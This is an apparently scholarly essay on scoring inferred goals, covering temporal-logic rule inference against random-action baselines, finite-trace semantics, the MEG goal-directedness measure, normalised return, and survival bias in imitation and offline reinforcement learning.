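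The state-based version can be unfair to an agent that does everything right but is unlucky, so the action-based version is meant to capture what the agent expected to happen. It starts with the same choice of skips, which determines the automaton state that accompanied each observed action. It then builds a policy that chooses with equal probability among the actions observed in each combined state. In combined states the demonstrator never visited, the policy chooses at random among all available actions. The scorer computes this policy's expected cost with the Bellman update and subtracts the random policy's cost once, however many demonstrations there are. With three demonstrations, a state-based score is therefore on roughly three times the scale of an action-based one.

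Both versions assume that the demonstrator knew the candidate rule and could adapt its actions to the automaton's state. Without this assumption, the scorer would miss patterns in which an agent acts differently in the same place depending on what it did before.

The original method scores the recorded behaviour and optimises only the choice of steps to skip. Kasenberg (2018) confirms this in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, defining the score as the violation cost of the "observed" policy minus that of the uniformly random one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead describe the method as comparing the violations of an optimal agent with those of a random agent. That would be a different score, independent of the demonstrations, because an optimal agent's cost shows how well anyone could follow a rule in a given environment, not whether the demonstrator was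 following it.

The method evaluates each formula on two criteria, net violation cost and length, and does not combine them into one number. It returns a list of Pareto efficient formulas, meaning those that no other formula in the search beats on both criteria. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the final choice to the system designer, who must decide how much extra length a better fit is worth.

In both of their experiments, a genetic algorithm searched for formulas by recombining and mutating a population of 100 over 50 generations. They ran each search 20 times and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

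### A task that almost never succeeds

The first environment, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can either try or not try. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying never does. The demonstrator's rule was "always good", so the best it could do was try at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it tried 30 times and reached the good state once. A random agent tries half the time, so it reaches the good state on 0.5% of its steps.

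A pass-or-fail score would be useless here because every demonstration starts in the bad state, which breaks the rule before the demonstrator acts.

The state-based score did little better. The true rule and "always false", a rule that no behaviour can satisfy, both scored −0.314. Both have two symbols, so length could not separate them either. The impossible rule was among the efficient formulas in 18 of the 20 runs, and in most runs it was the only one, while the true rule was among them in two.

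The exact tie is odd. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not state their discount factor, but the tied score equals 3 × (0.99¹¹ − 1), which suggests they used 0.99. With that factor, their definition of violation cost gives the true rule a score of about −0.85. The impossible rule should score zero, because the demonstrator and the random agent both incur the maximum cost. The tie may therefore come from the program rather than the definition.

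Even so, outcomes alone would give the scorer almost no evidence, because the true rule's −0.85 would depend entirely on one lucky step. Each of the two demonstrations that never reached the good state has a net cost of about +0.05, slightly worse than random. Thirty attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, all fail about 74% of the time, and the true rule would then score worse than both random actions and the impossible rule.

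The action-based score put the true rule on the list in all 20 runs, with a net cost of −0.46. Always trying raises the chance of a good state from 0.5% to 1% per step, and at a discount of 0.99 all future steps have a total weight of 100, so the net cost should be about −0.5. This advantage over random actions is tiny compared with the maximum cost of 100, but it reflects what the agent did and does not depend on whether an attempt succeeded.

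However, the looser rule "always good now or at the next step" scored −0.94, about twice as well as the true rule. Under it, every success lets the scorer keep two steps, the good one and a bad one before it, which roughly doubles the benefit of trying. The true rule stayed on the list because it has two symbols and the looser one has five. A designer who used net violation cost alone would have picked the wrong rule, so the length criterion deserves as much credit as the baseline for the action-based result.

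### A task where many rules beat random

The second environment, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and contains the vacuum-cleaning robot. The robot chose its actions to minimise the violation cost of its rule, which was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search never returned the formula for this rule as an efficient solution under either version of the score. The table compares this formula with three that the search did return.

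| Rule | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs that returned it, under each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 of 20 |
| Always eventually clean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 of 20 |
| Always (clean at the next step, or just vacuumed) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2 of 20 |
| Always ((next vacuum) until clean), the generating rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 of 20 |

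The search found the generating rule, but "always eventually clean" is shorter and scores better, so the generating rule dropped off the list. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that this is not much of a failure, because the simpler formulas lead to the same behaviour in this environment and "always clean" arguably describes the robot's behaviour better than the formula they gave it. I think they are right about the behaviour, but if so, these demonstrations contain very little evidence for choosing among the rules.

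All four rules score far better than random actions, probably because of the battery. The robot can't finish the job without recharging, and a robot that acts at random will often run flat first. The room then stays dirty permanently, which heavily violates any rule that requires a clean room. Almost any competent cleaning will therefore score well by comparison, whichever of these rules the robot was following.

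The generating rule and the best-scoring rule are 1.6 units apart on the state-based score, less than 1% of their distance from random. A large advantage over the baseline is good evidence that the robot was doing something about the dirt, but identifying which rule it was following requires comparing the candidates' scores, which differ very little here.

The state-based list also includes "always eventually (undock until clean)", which holds for exactly the same sequences as "always eventually clean". The longer formula scored 0.0003 better, presumably because of numerical error, and this was enough to put it on the list in two runs. A scorer should therefore treat equivalent formulas as one candidate and ignore score differences below the precision of the calculation.

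It would help to observe the robot in a situation where the candidate rules call for different actions, because more demonstrations from the same starting point would only produce the same recording. As future work, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the learner could change the environment or propose new ones and ask the demonstrator to act in them.

### The cost of the computation

The method is slow. In SlimChance, which has only two states and two actions, a state-based search took about three minutes and an action-based search about six. In CleaningWorld, the state-based search averaged 5 hours 19 minutes and the action-based search 9 hours 9 minutes. The action-based search there covered 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, so it took roughly 6.6 seconds per formula.

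Most of the difficulty comes from combining the environment with a new automaton for every candidate. The time for one round of Bellman updates grows with the number of automaton states and actions, and with the square of the number of environment states. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also concede that a simple reward function would describe the aim in both of their environments, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find that function faster.

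Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues criticise these running times and propose information gain as a faster alternative. Their search took 95 seconds, but it covered a different environment and a fixed set of candidates, so the times are not directly comparable.

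## Deciding what the demonstrator does after the recording ends

In the last example, the demonstrator avoided the hazard for all ten recorded steps and still had a violation cost of 1.20, all of it from steps after the recording ended. A violation cost covers an infinite sequence, so the scorer has to decide what follows the last observed step. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume random actions. A different assumption can change a score tenfold or reverse the ranking of two rules.

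Rules written in temporal logic are hard to score on a finite recording because "always" and "eventually" refer to an unlimited future. An observer can avoid this problem by judging only the recorded steps or by leaving the verdict open. Otherwise the observer has to assume something about the future, usually that the demonstrator keeps obeying the rule or starts acting at random.

### What a recording can settle

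A recording can confirm the rule "eventually goal", because once the agent has reached the goal, nothing it does later can change that. A recording can refute "always not hazard" but can't confirm it, because an agent that has avoided the hazard for ten steps may still touch it on the eleventh. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) states the general principle that "eventually" and "until" need a witness within a finite time, while "always" holds unless something violates it within a finite time.

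Engineers who monitor running software have the same problem, because a log is also finite. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A rule is true if every continuation of the log satisfies it, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is "not p until init", which means that nothing bad (p) happens before the program calls its start-up function (init). The rule becomes permanently false if the bad event comes first and permanently true if the start-up call does. Before either event the verdict is inconclusive, and they argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users at this point.

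The grid has a rule of the same form, "do not touch the hazard until you reach the goal". In all five demonstrations, the agent reached the goal without touching the hazard, so this rule and "reach the goal at least once" are both satisfied, and no assumption about what the agent does next can change that. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* calls a recording that guarantees a rule is satisfied, whatever happens next, a good prefix. Co-safety rules are those for which every satisfying run has a good prefix.

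"Never touch the hazard" remains inconclusive in all five cases. Counting inconclusive recordings first as failures and then as successes would give bounds on the observed satisfaction rate, but those bounds would be 0 and 1. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes a related pair of semantics by Eisner and colleagues for logs that stop early. The missing remainder satisfies every formula in the weak view and none in the strong view, so ten safe steps satisfy the hazard rule in the weak view and violate it in the strong one.

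Some rules never get a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a rule that the system eventually acknowledges every request. Any log could continue with every request acknowledged or with one left unacknowledged for ever. They therefore split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". This helps an engineer who needs an alarm, but both verdicts depend on a guess about the future.

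Three-valued verdicts also suit monitoring better than inference because a single irreparable violation makes the verdict false. The cleaning robot broke its own rule at its third action, when it went back to the dock with dirt still on the floor. No continuation can repair that, so a monitor would report the rule as false, even though the robot chose its actions to violate the rule as little as possible. In software a single violation may well be a bug, but an agent's lapse does not prove that it had a different aim.

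### Treating the last step as the end

Judging a rule only on the observed steps always settles whether a demonstration satisfies it. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi study the version of temporal logic that is evaluated this way. "Always" means at every step through the last observed one, and "eventually" means at some step no later than that. Under these definitions, all five demonstrations satisfy both the hazard rule and the goal rule.

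Rules that combine the two operators can change meaning when the run is finite. Over an infinite run, "always eventually clean" means that the room becomes clean again and again. Over a finite run, it means only that the room is clean at the last step, because there is no later step at which it could become clean. De Giacomo and Vardi show that "eventually always clean" also means this over a finite run. The verdict then depends on when the recording stopped. The cleaning robot's recording ended with one unit of dirt on the floor, so it violates "always eventually clean", but a recording with one more vacuuming step would have satisfied it. On the recorded steps alone, the robot violated all four of the rules compared in the previous section, including its own.

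Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid the problem by using specifications that cover only sequences of a fixed length, such as "event A occurred in the last 20 steps", and demonstrations of that same length. Their operators also refer to earlier steps rather than later ones. "Historically" means at all earlier steps, "once" means at some earlier step, and "since" links the present to the last time something happened. All of these can be evaluated at the last step from the recording alone. The drawback is that the number of steps becomes part of the rule and affects the random satisfaction rate.

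Another approach is to pad the recording with something harmless so that the scorer can use tools made for infinite sequences. In a common version, an "end" event repeats forever and every other label is false. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) provides an automatic check for whether this padding can change a verdict. It shows that the padding is safe for all but one of the standard patterns in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, although researchers had assumed it was always safe. The exception is the pattern that forbids task B from coming directly after task A. When applied to finite sequences, its usual formula also unintentionally forbids A from being the last task in the run.

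Padding is also unsafe for "always a". The label a is false after the end event, so the padded sequence violates the rule even if a held at every recorded step. Padding doesn't affect "never touch the hazard", because "hazard" is also false after the end event. If "dirty" and "clean" are separate labels, a robot in a spotless room would therefore pass "never dirty" but fail "always clean", so the verdict depends on how the rule is worded.

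De Giacomo and colleagues mention that one could instead repeat the last recorded state forever. They consider this suitable when labels describe the state of the world, but find the end event more natural when labels describe actions. Repeating the last state can change which recorded step a scorer counts as the violation. If the wet robot's recording stopped on the recharging tile, a scorer who repeated that state would skip the water, as in the earlier example, but one who assumed that the robot moved on and never broke the rule again would skip the recharging.

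### Assuming compliance or assuming random actions

An agent that has avoided a hazard for ten steps will probably keep avoiding it. But the scorer is trying to find out which rule the agent follows, and assuming that the agent keeps following the rule being scored gives it a different future for each candidate. Two rules may agree on every recorded step but require opposite behaviour afterwards. Both would then gain from behaviour that nobody saw, even though the agent could not do both.

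Kasenberg and Scheutz instead assume that the demonstrator acts randomly after the recording ends. They call this assumption "probably incorrect" but give two reasons for using it. First, assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to satisfy the formula would artificially lower the net violation cost. Second, random actions require less computation, because the program has already computed the random policy's cost from every combined state for the baseline and can look up the value for the state where the recording stopped.

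The first reason is the stronger one. A scorer who knows that the assumption is false can still use it if it has little effect on the comparison, and the random agent on the other side of the subtraction also goes on acting at random. For a recording of T steps, the net violation cost splits into two parts:

net cost = (C − C_random) + γᵀ · (V_end − V_random)

C is the cost of the recorded steps that the scorer skips, and C_random is the random agent's expected cost over the same number of steps. V_end is the future cost of random actions from the position where the demonstrator stopped. V_random is the average of that future cost over the positions where a random agent would be by then. "Position" includes the state of the automaton, such as whether the robot is wet.

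If the demonstrator stops in a position that is no better or worse than average, the second part is zero and the unobserved steps drop out. The hazard example works this way because the chance of touching the hazard is the same everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random agent's total cost is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. The demonstrator's cost under random continuation is 0.99¹⁰ × 10, or 9.04, so its net cost is −0.96. Under continued compliance, its cost is zero and its net cost is −10, with about 90% of that advantage coming from unobserved steps. (If the known, safe starting position counts as step 0 and the ten random steps follow it, the net costs are −0.95 and −9.9.)

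The discount factor determines how large this share is:

| Discount factor | Net cost, random continuation | Net cost, continued compliance | Share of the latter from unobserved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.65 | −1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | −0.80 | −2 | 60% |
| 0.99 | −0.96 | −10 | 90% |
| 0.999 | −1.00 | −100 | 99% |

Under random continuation, the net cost tends to −1 as the discount factor approaches 1, because a random agent touches the hazard once in ten steps on average and the demonstrator did not touch it. Under continued compliance, the net cost grows without limit, even though every row uses the same ten recorded steps. Discounting keeps the total finite, but a factor of 0.99 still puts most of the weight on steps after the recording ends. A recording would need 69 steps to cover half of the weight and about 230 to cover 90%.

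### When the final position decides the score

The value of the final position does not always cancel. In CleaningWorld, the rule "always clean" had a state-based score of −208.70 over three identical demonstrations, or about −69.6 each. The room was dirty at every recorded point, so the robot received the full penalty at each step and cannot have done better than random actions during the recording. Its entire advantage comes from the position where it stopped.

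At that point the robot had three units of charge and one unit of dirt left to remove. A robot acting at random has a good chance of vacuuming once before its battery dies, and after that the room stays clean. At the start, the robot had the same charge but five units of dirt, which random actions would rarely remove. The robot therefore gets credit for bringing the room to a state from which random actions could finish cleaning it.

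That seems reasonable to reward, since an agent that wants a clean room has to make progress before it succeeds. But it means random continuation still takes the future into account, so −69.6 does not measure how well the robot kept the room clean during the recording. Reporting the two parts of the net cost separately would help, because if a rule gains only from the final position, that gain depends entirely on what random actions would do next.

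The action-based score makes a different assumption, although Kasenberg and Scheutz introduce both scores together. They use random continuation to choose which recorded steps to skip, but the policy they build from the observed actions runs for ever. In SlimChance, the demonstrator tried at every step, so the modelled agent keeps trying for ever. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 90% of its advantage over random actions again comes from steps after the recording.

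Repeating observed actions is easier to defend than assuming compliance, because it extends what the agent did, whether or not that satisfies the rule. The assumption can still be wrong. Bauer and colleagues warn against a similar step in software monitoring. When a log returns to an earlier state, an engineer can't infer that the program could repeat the loop for ever, because the log usually shows only some of the program's variables. A scorer with a full model of the environment can establish that a loop is possible, but not that the agent would choose to repeat it.

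### How the horizon changes the ranking

Pass-or-fail scores are much more sensitive to the continuation. Suppose the observer still has five ten-step demonstrations but wants to judge the rules over a longer horizon. The table below puts expected satisfaction rates into the information gain formula as if they had been observed. This arithmetic is illustrative, since Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply the formula only to complete recordings. Scores are in nats. The last two rules need only one column each because the demonstrations already determine whether they are satisfied.

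| Horizon in steps | Never touch the hazard, continued compliance | Never touch the hazard, random continuation | Reach the goal at least once | No hazard until the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 4.57 | 6.59 |
| 11 | 5.79 | 3.78 | 4.21 | 6.41 |
| 20 | 10.54 | 0.86 | 2.22 | 5.69 |
| 50 | 26.34 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 5.49 |

At ten steps, the hazard rule scores higher than the goal rule, as before. At fifty steps, the hazard rule scores 26.3 against the goal rule's 0.40 if the demonstrator keeps complying, but 0.03 against 0.40 if the demonstrator acts randomly after the recording ends. In the random case the order reverses at the eleventh step, so an observer who adds a single random step to each recording would rank the goal rule higher.

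Under continued compliance, the demonstrator is assumed to keep avoiding the hazard after the recording ends. Each extra step adds 0.53 nats to the hazard rule's score because the random agent becomes less likely to have avoided the hazard throughout. Its chance of doing so for fifty steps is 0.5%. Under random continuation, the demonstrator takes forty random steps after the ten recorded ones, so its chance of avoiding the hazard for all fifty falls to 1.5%. That is nearly three times the random agent's chance, but the information gain is small because both rates are so close to zero.

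Random continuation works for violation costs but not for pass-or-fail scores. Costs add up, so a violation at step 30 leaves the credit for the first ten steps intact, and the random agent's total includes the same expected violation. Under pass-or-fail scoring, touching the hazard once after the recording fails the whole trajectory, regardless of what the demonstrator did during the recording.

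The goal rule's score falls for another reason. A random agent reaches the goal within ten steps 40% of the time and within fifty steps 92% of the time, so success over the longer horizon is weaker evidence for the rule. Without discounting, as the horizon grows, a random agent's satisfaction rate approaches 0 for rules like "never touch the hazard" and 1 for rules like "reach the goal at least once". The scorer can then raise the hazard rule's score as high as they like by assuming a longer record of compliance, but the goal rule can't gain anything.

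Random behaviour satisfies some rules at an intermediate rate even over long horizons. Given unlimited steps, a random agent reaches the goal before the hazard a third of the time, so "no hazard until the goal" scores about 5.49 nats at any long horizon. Environments with traps also produce intermediate rates, because a robot acting at random may finish cleaning or run out of charge, and either outcome is permanent. Rules that a single early event settles therefore work best with long horizons.

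The observer can also score a recording without choosing a continuation, by adding up the probabilities, under a model of the demonstrator, of all the full-length runs that begin with it. Suppose the hazard rule covers fifty steps and the modelled agent always obeys it. Under the maximum entropy model, each safe fifty-step run is 1/0.9⁵⁰ times as probable as under random actions. A random agent completes the forty steps after the recording safely with probability 0.9⁴⁰. The recording is therefore 0.9⁴⁰/0.9⁵⁰, or 2.87, times as probable as under random actions, the same ratio as for a ten-step rule.

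Five such recordings give 5.27 nats at every horizon. The goal rule still falls to 0.40 at fifty steps, because an agent with fifty steps to reach the goal doesn't have to arrive within ten. This method treats only recorded steps as evidence, which makes it the better choice for pass-or-fail rules over a long horizon. However, the observer has to assume how far ahead the agent was looking and how often it succeeds over the full horizon, which no recording shows.

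### Episodes that end, are cut short or vary in length

If episodes end naturally, the random agent's episodes should end the same way. Suppose that a run now ends only when the agent touches the hazard or reaches the goal. "Never touch the hazard" and "reach the goal" then agree on every run that ends, and a random agent satisfies both a third of the time. Five successful demonstrations give each rule 5.49 nats, and more demonstrations in this environment cannot separate the two rules. Adding random steps after such an ending would make no sense, because the agent could no longer touch anything.

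Recordings that stop at a fixed time are different because the agent keeps acting afterwards. If the rule covers only the recorded period, the observer can judge the recorded steps alone. For rules about lasting behaviour, net violation cost with random continuation is a cautious choice, provided that the scorer checks how much of the result comes from the final position. Assuming that the agent continues to comply requires other evidence, such as longer recordings of the same agent. If those recordings exist, it would be simpler to score them instead.

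Sometimes the person recording stops because of what the agent has done. Suppose a researcher films an agent for up to fifty steps but stops as soon as it reaches the goal, and all five recordings last ten steps. The random agent should still get up to fifty steps, because the researcher would have allowed it that many. It would reach the goal in 92% of its runs, so the rule "reach the goal before filming stops" scores 0.40 nats. Limiting the random agent to ten steps would wrongly raise the score to 4.57 nats. An observer who wants to credit the agent's speed should test a rule about speed, such as "reach the goal within ten steps", and should choose the limit before looking at the recordings.

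Recordings of different lengths need separate random rates. Suppose that the five demonstrations last 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 steps, for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, and that all of them satisfy both original rules. The average length is still ten, and the hazard rule still scores 5.27 nats because its score depends only on the total number of steps. The goal rule rises from 4.57 to 5.86 nats, above the hazard rule, because a random agent rarely reaches the goal within two steps. Using the average length for all five would wrongly rank the hazard rule first.

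Net violation cost with random continuation automatically adjusts for the length of the recording. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two-step recording contributes −0.20 to the hazard rule's score and the 18-step recording contributes −1.65, so an agent gets credit roughly in proportion to how long it was recorded. Assuming continued compliance instead would give both recordings −10.

The discount factor can also represent uncertainty about when an episode ends. Weighting a cost at step t by γᵗ gives the same expected total as letting the episode end with probability 1 − γ after each step. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to episodes that average 100 steps, and 0.9 to episodes that average ten. For episodes that end at random and last about ten steps, 0.9 is therefore the natural choice, since 0.99 would give most of the weight to steps that few episodes reach.

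## Scoring a reward function against random actions

Researchers have scored a reward function by how well it predicts the agent's actions, by how well a new agent performs after training on it, and by its distance from another reward function. All three methods use random actions, but for different purposes. A scorer can judge a specification by counting successes or skipped steps, but a reward function doesn't divide behaviour into successes and failures. The demonstrator's total reward doesn't measure fit either, because rescaling the rewards changes it.

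### Predicting the agent's actions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a reward function predicts an agent's actions than a uniform guess does.

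A reward function on its own predicts only what a perfect agent would do. Most agents make mistakes, and a model that gives mistakes zero probability fails at the first one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each average reward that some policy could attain, using the most random policy that earns that average. They pick the model that best predicts the agent's actions, and from the log-probability it gives those actions they subtract the log-probability of a uniform guess.

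In a Markov decision process, these models differ only in one number, β, which sets how strongly the model favours reward. If the agent chooses among k actions at each step, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

where π_β(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent took at step t, and E averages over the agent's own behaviour. At β = 0 the model is the uniform random policy. A large β makes it nearly optimal, and a negative β makes it seek low rewards.

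The scorer computes π_β with the same backward calculation as in the causal entropy model for specifications. The only change is that every step adds β times its reward, whereas a specification adds θ once, at the end of a successful run. To find the best β, the scorer can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a starting β and compute π_β.
2. Compare the agent's average total reward with the average that π_β would earn in the same environment.
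3. Raise β if the agent earns more than the model, and lower it if the agent earns less.
4. Repeat until the averages match, then compute the score.

This works because predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so any local maximum the search finds is also the global maximum. For an optimal agent, β grows without limit, but the score approaches a finite value.

The paper's example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With β = ln 2, the model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Under a uniform guess, the average is ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores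 0.69.

For a single choice like this one, MEG equals the information gain of the rule "get the cheese", which has an observed satisfaction rate of 0.8 and a random rate of 0.5. The two scores differ over longer runs, where a reward function can also distinguish degrees of success.

### Scale, bounds and sign

Doubling every reward leaves MEG unchanged, because the best β is then half as large and the model's predictions stay the same. With β fixed at 1, doubling the rewards would change the score. A mouse that always takes the cheese would get an average log-probability of −0.13 under the original reward and −0.018 under the doubled one, so it would seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour was the same. The 80% mouse would drop from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a uniform guess.

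MEG is never negative, because the uniform random policy is always one of the models. It is zero for an agent that acts uniformly at random, and for every agent under a constant reward. The maximum is ln k for each decision among k actions, or 13.9 nats for ten decisions among four actions. An agent reaches the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so a scorer who compares tasks of different lengths should divide each score by the maximum for its task.

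The formula also gives the maximum score to an agent whose policy is the single worst one. A mouse that walks away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, just like the mouse that walks towards it, because β = −ln 2 predicts it equally well. Information gain likewise gives a rule and its negation the same score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this symmetry because they want to know how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident. They mention that a simple fix is to make the score negative when the agent earns less than random actions would. That version is better for finding out what the agent is aiming for.

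The score is biased upward when it is computed from recordings rather than a known policy. The scorer replaces the expectation with an average over the recordings, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as an unbiased estimate. That would be true for a fixed β, but the scorer fits β to the same recordings. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of zero, yet after one recorded choice the estimate is always 0.69, because an infinite β, positive or negative, predicts a single choice perfectly. The bias shrinks with more data, averaging 0.12 after five choices, but it matters when an observer has only a few short demonstrations.

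### Worse actions and easier goals in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

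They calculated one score for this true reward and another for an unknown reward. For the unknown reward, a small neural network assigned a reward to each state, and the program adjusted both the network and β to predict the agent as well as possible.

In the first experiment, the agent took the best action except that, with probability ε, it picked one at random. Both scores, given here in nats, fell towards zero as ε rose:

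| ε | True reward | Unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

At ε = 0.1, the unknown reward explains the agent about ten times as well as the true one. This may be because the only thing about the agent that affects the score for a known reward is its average total reward. The model's log-probabilities for a run add up, on average, to β times the total reward minus a constant, so two agents with the same average get the same score however they earn it. A few slips over the cliff may give a mostly competent agent the same average as a much more random model. The network can avoid this by assigning a smaller penalty to the squares where the agent slips.

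In the second experiment, the agent was always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Goal squares | True reward | Unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the true reward fell by about half as the goal became easier, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. Doing well under an easy reward is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it, just as satisfying a specification is weak evidence when random actions often satisfy it too.

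The score for the unknown reward stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts that behaviour better than the true reward does. With four goal squares, an observer who picked the highest-scoring reward would therefore choose one that is too narrow. Information gain has a similar problem because it favours the strictest rule that all the demonstrations satisfy.

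With one goal square, the score was 34.3 when the reward was unknown and 37.8 with the true reward. A complete search over rewards that included the true one would score at least as high as the true reward. The program instead improves the fit step by step and may stop at a local maximum, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

### What the scorer has to supply

To compute π_β for MEG, the scorer must be able to run other policies in the agent's environment or have a model of it, so a recording of the agent's behaviour is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in large environments, and their experiments ran on a laptop.

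The scorer also has to choose which variables the reward may depend on. If it may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some reward function favours exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to score a language model against the text it produces. Leaving out variables the agent cares about can make a strongly goal-directed agent look aimless. A low score means the chosen variables contain little evidence of a goal, but the agent may still have one.

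Leaving out the distant future is less of a problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as high for the best-fitting reward over tomorrow's outcome as for the best-fitting reward over next week's. An observer with a short recording can therefore still find evidence of a long-term aim, although the aim may look like one for tomorrow.

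Finally, the score covers only the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the run in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A reward may also predict behaviour well in one setting only because it happens to coincide there with the agent's actual goal.

### Placing a return between random and expert

In benchmarks, the researcher usually knows the true reward and wants to know whether a learning method has recovered it. The common test is to train a new agent on the inferred reward and measure its return, the total it collects, under the true one. Researchers often put the result on a scale:

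normalised return = (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Normalised return gives random actions a score of 0 and the expert a score of 1. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports its results this way. The 80% mouse scores 0.6, because it earns 0.6 on average while a random mouse earns 0 and a perfect one earns 1. Its MEG is only 28% of the maximum. The mouse that walks away from the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.6, so normalised return distinguishes seeking a reward from avoiding it.

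Subtracting the random return matters most when that return is already high. Suppose an agent earns one point for each step on which it avoids a hazard, and random actions have a 10% chance of touching the hazard on each step. Over ten steps, random actions earn 9 points on average and an expert earns 10. A new agent that earns 9.5 has reached 95% of the expert's return, but its normalised return is only 0.5. Normalising also magnifies measurement errors, since an error of 0.2 points in the new agent's return changes its normalised return by 0.2 but its unadjusted share of the expert's return by only 0.02.

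An inferred reward can be wrong even when its normalised return is good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. A program that infers the order A, C, B produces an agent that goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. A correct reward can also score badly if the training goes wrong for unrelated reasons.

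One of their experiments shows how much the result can depend on which agent the researcher tests. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward and an agent together. In a maze task, two versions of the method produced agents with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the same two inferred rewards, the returns were −27.3 and −30.7. The inferred rewards were apparently reasonable where the first agents went, but not where the new ones did.

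### Good behaviour from empty rewards

Setting the zero point at the score of random actions doesn't protect against another kind of false success. Unlike a random agent, a new agent has been trained, and training can produce good behaviour even if the reward contains no information about the task.

Kostrikov and colleagues found this in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner receives a reward for actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. One common formula for this reward is never negative. They replaced the classifier with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same reward. On Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forwards without falling, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. It used no demonstrations but still beat behavioural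 cloning, which copies the recorded actions directly.

This is consistent with the earlier result that all policies are equally good under a constant reward, because that result assumes that a run never ends early. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so with a constant positive reward, the agent earns more the longer it stays upright. The same would happen in the hazard example if touching the hazard ended the run. With one point per step, a careful agent would earn 10 points over ten steps and a random one about 6.5.

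A constant negative reward instead encourages the agent to end the run quickly, which helps if the run ends at the goal and hurts if it ends in a fall. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, and calls the opposite effect of a constant positive reward survival bias. The formula that worked on Hopper without any learning failed completely on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by also learning a reward for the state after the run ends, so the method no longer favours long or short runs by default.

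A related problem occurs in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On Hopper, the resulting agents often performed much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward. The effect appeared with several algorithms and across dozens of datasets.

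Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms combined with selective recordings. Offline algorithms penalise actions that might lead to situations missing from the data, so the agent learns to stay in situations the data cover. In one of their grids, the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and contact with the lava ended a recording early. An agent that preferred long recordings therefore avoided the lava and found the key, whichever of the three wrong rewards it was trained on.

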